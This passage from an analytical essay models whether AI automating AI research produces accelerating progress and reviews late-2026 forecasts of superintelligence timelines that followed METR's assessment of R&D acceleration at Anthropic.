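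If a system learned nothing from outside, its complexity could grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds, though it could still become much more useful by computing. For skills that depend on facts about the world, the lack of data would limit A. AI companies run experiments and collect data, which can raise this limit but takes time. If a company had to watch people use a new model for a month before it knew what to fix, the generation time would be at least a month for any round that relied on this information.

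The number of chips appears in the equation as C^λ. With λ = 0.6, doubling the chips makes progress about 1.5 times as fast at any given level of A. Steady growth in chips can also sustain software progress that would otherwise slow down. If β is greater than λ and AI does all the research, the growth rate of A eventually approaches

λ/(β − λ) × growth rate of C

For example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 1.2 the returns are only 0.5, so progress on fixed chips would slow down. But if the number of chips kept growing by a factor of 3.3 each year, software efficiency would eventually grow at the same rate. So a proof that software progress levels off without more chips would not show that AI progress levels off.

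Bounds on running time also leave out improvements in quality. The lower bound for matrix multiplication limits how fast a program can multiply two matrices, but a new architecture may need fewer or smaller multiplications for the same task. Eth and Davidson count any improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many AIs would, so their measure includes quality. Ord points out that modelling intelligence itself is harder, since researchers don't agree on how to measure it. The value of p depends on the scale used. If A doubles every year, p is 1, but the logarithm of A rises by the same amount every year, so on that scale p is 0.

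Efficiency could also grow enormously without improving every skill. Ord notes that much recent progress came from training on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might fail at tasks without such answers. A could then rise sharply while the abilities that matter for choosing research directions improved slowly.

Constant factors matter more in forecasts of AI progress than in complexity theory. A speedup that applies equally to every round changes k but not p, so it doesn't create an asymptote. But if AI made all research ten times as fast, a decade's progress would take a year, which Ord considers potentially dangerous even though the curve would keep its shape.

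### The forecasts of November 2026

Forecasters had little direct evidence that AI was speeding up AI research as a whole until METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the investigators spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

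The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

If the pace of AI progress has doubled, researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that capability depends on both software and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve roughly 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Software research in turn needs both labour and chips for experiments. If the two are equally important, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she estimates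 that labour has to increase about 10 times, though she is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about 12 times.

Cotra's assumption about labour and chips amounts to setting λ to 1/2 in the growth equation. With fixed chips, p would then exceed 1 only if β were below 1/2, unless better software also made experiments need less compute. A tenfold increase in labour is therefore compatible with p either above or below 1. Cotra thinks it reasonable to expect the acceleration to compound, in which case a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

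The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They ask when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. All of them think this will probably happen in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Their methods gave these dates for the AI researcher:

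| Method | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Full model, fitted to a current speedup of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in skill at choosing research continues | July or September 2027 |
| AI's help increases faster with each gain in capability | July or December 2027 |
| Automation of tasks at Anthropic continues to spread | late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of their speedup keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

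Most of these methods don't require p to exceed 1. The extrapolations of research skill, automation and staff estimates assume only that a recent trend will continue for another year or so, and leave out any extra acceleration from further automation. They also assume that skill on measurable tasks carries over to real research and that no new bottleneck appears. The full model includes the feedback from automation, and it gives a later date if one also assumes the speedup was only 1.2 in May. Lifland and colleagues also cite a model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in around a year, but only if software progress can accelerate without more hardware, which requires p to exceed 1.

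The forecasts have changed quickly. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted, a figure later raised to 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that its authors' expectations had hardly changed, and even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7 by November. So the new forecasts depend heavily on one report, and if its estimate is too high, much of the revision would have to be reversed.

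Some forecasters expect slower progress or doubt that a feedback loop has started. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of reactions to the report, notes that many sceptics remain. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel has changed his forecast and now expects superintelligence by 2030. That date leaves time for several more generations of models, so his forecast could hold with longer rounds and weaker feedback than a forecast for 2027 would require.

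Other explanations of the recent acceleration don't involve a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If reasoning models were a single improvement, they resemble the one bond. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before METR's assessment, Todd doubted that a feedback loop was responsible. He suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up with its competitors, or might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't repeat.

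METR's investigators are confident that faster growth in compute doesn't explain the change, which counts against one of Todd's suggestions. The lower figure of 1.4 with other companies' models included makes it more plausible that Anthropic was catching up. But these explanations cover only the acceleration so far. Progress would level off once AI does most of the research only if λ/β were below 1 and growth in chips were too slow to compensate, or if A were close to a ceiling. A minimum generation time would not be enough, since growth could continue at a constant exponential rate.
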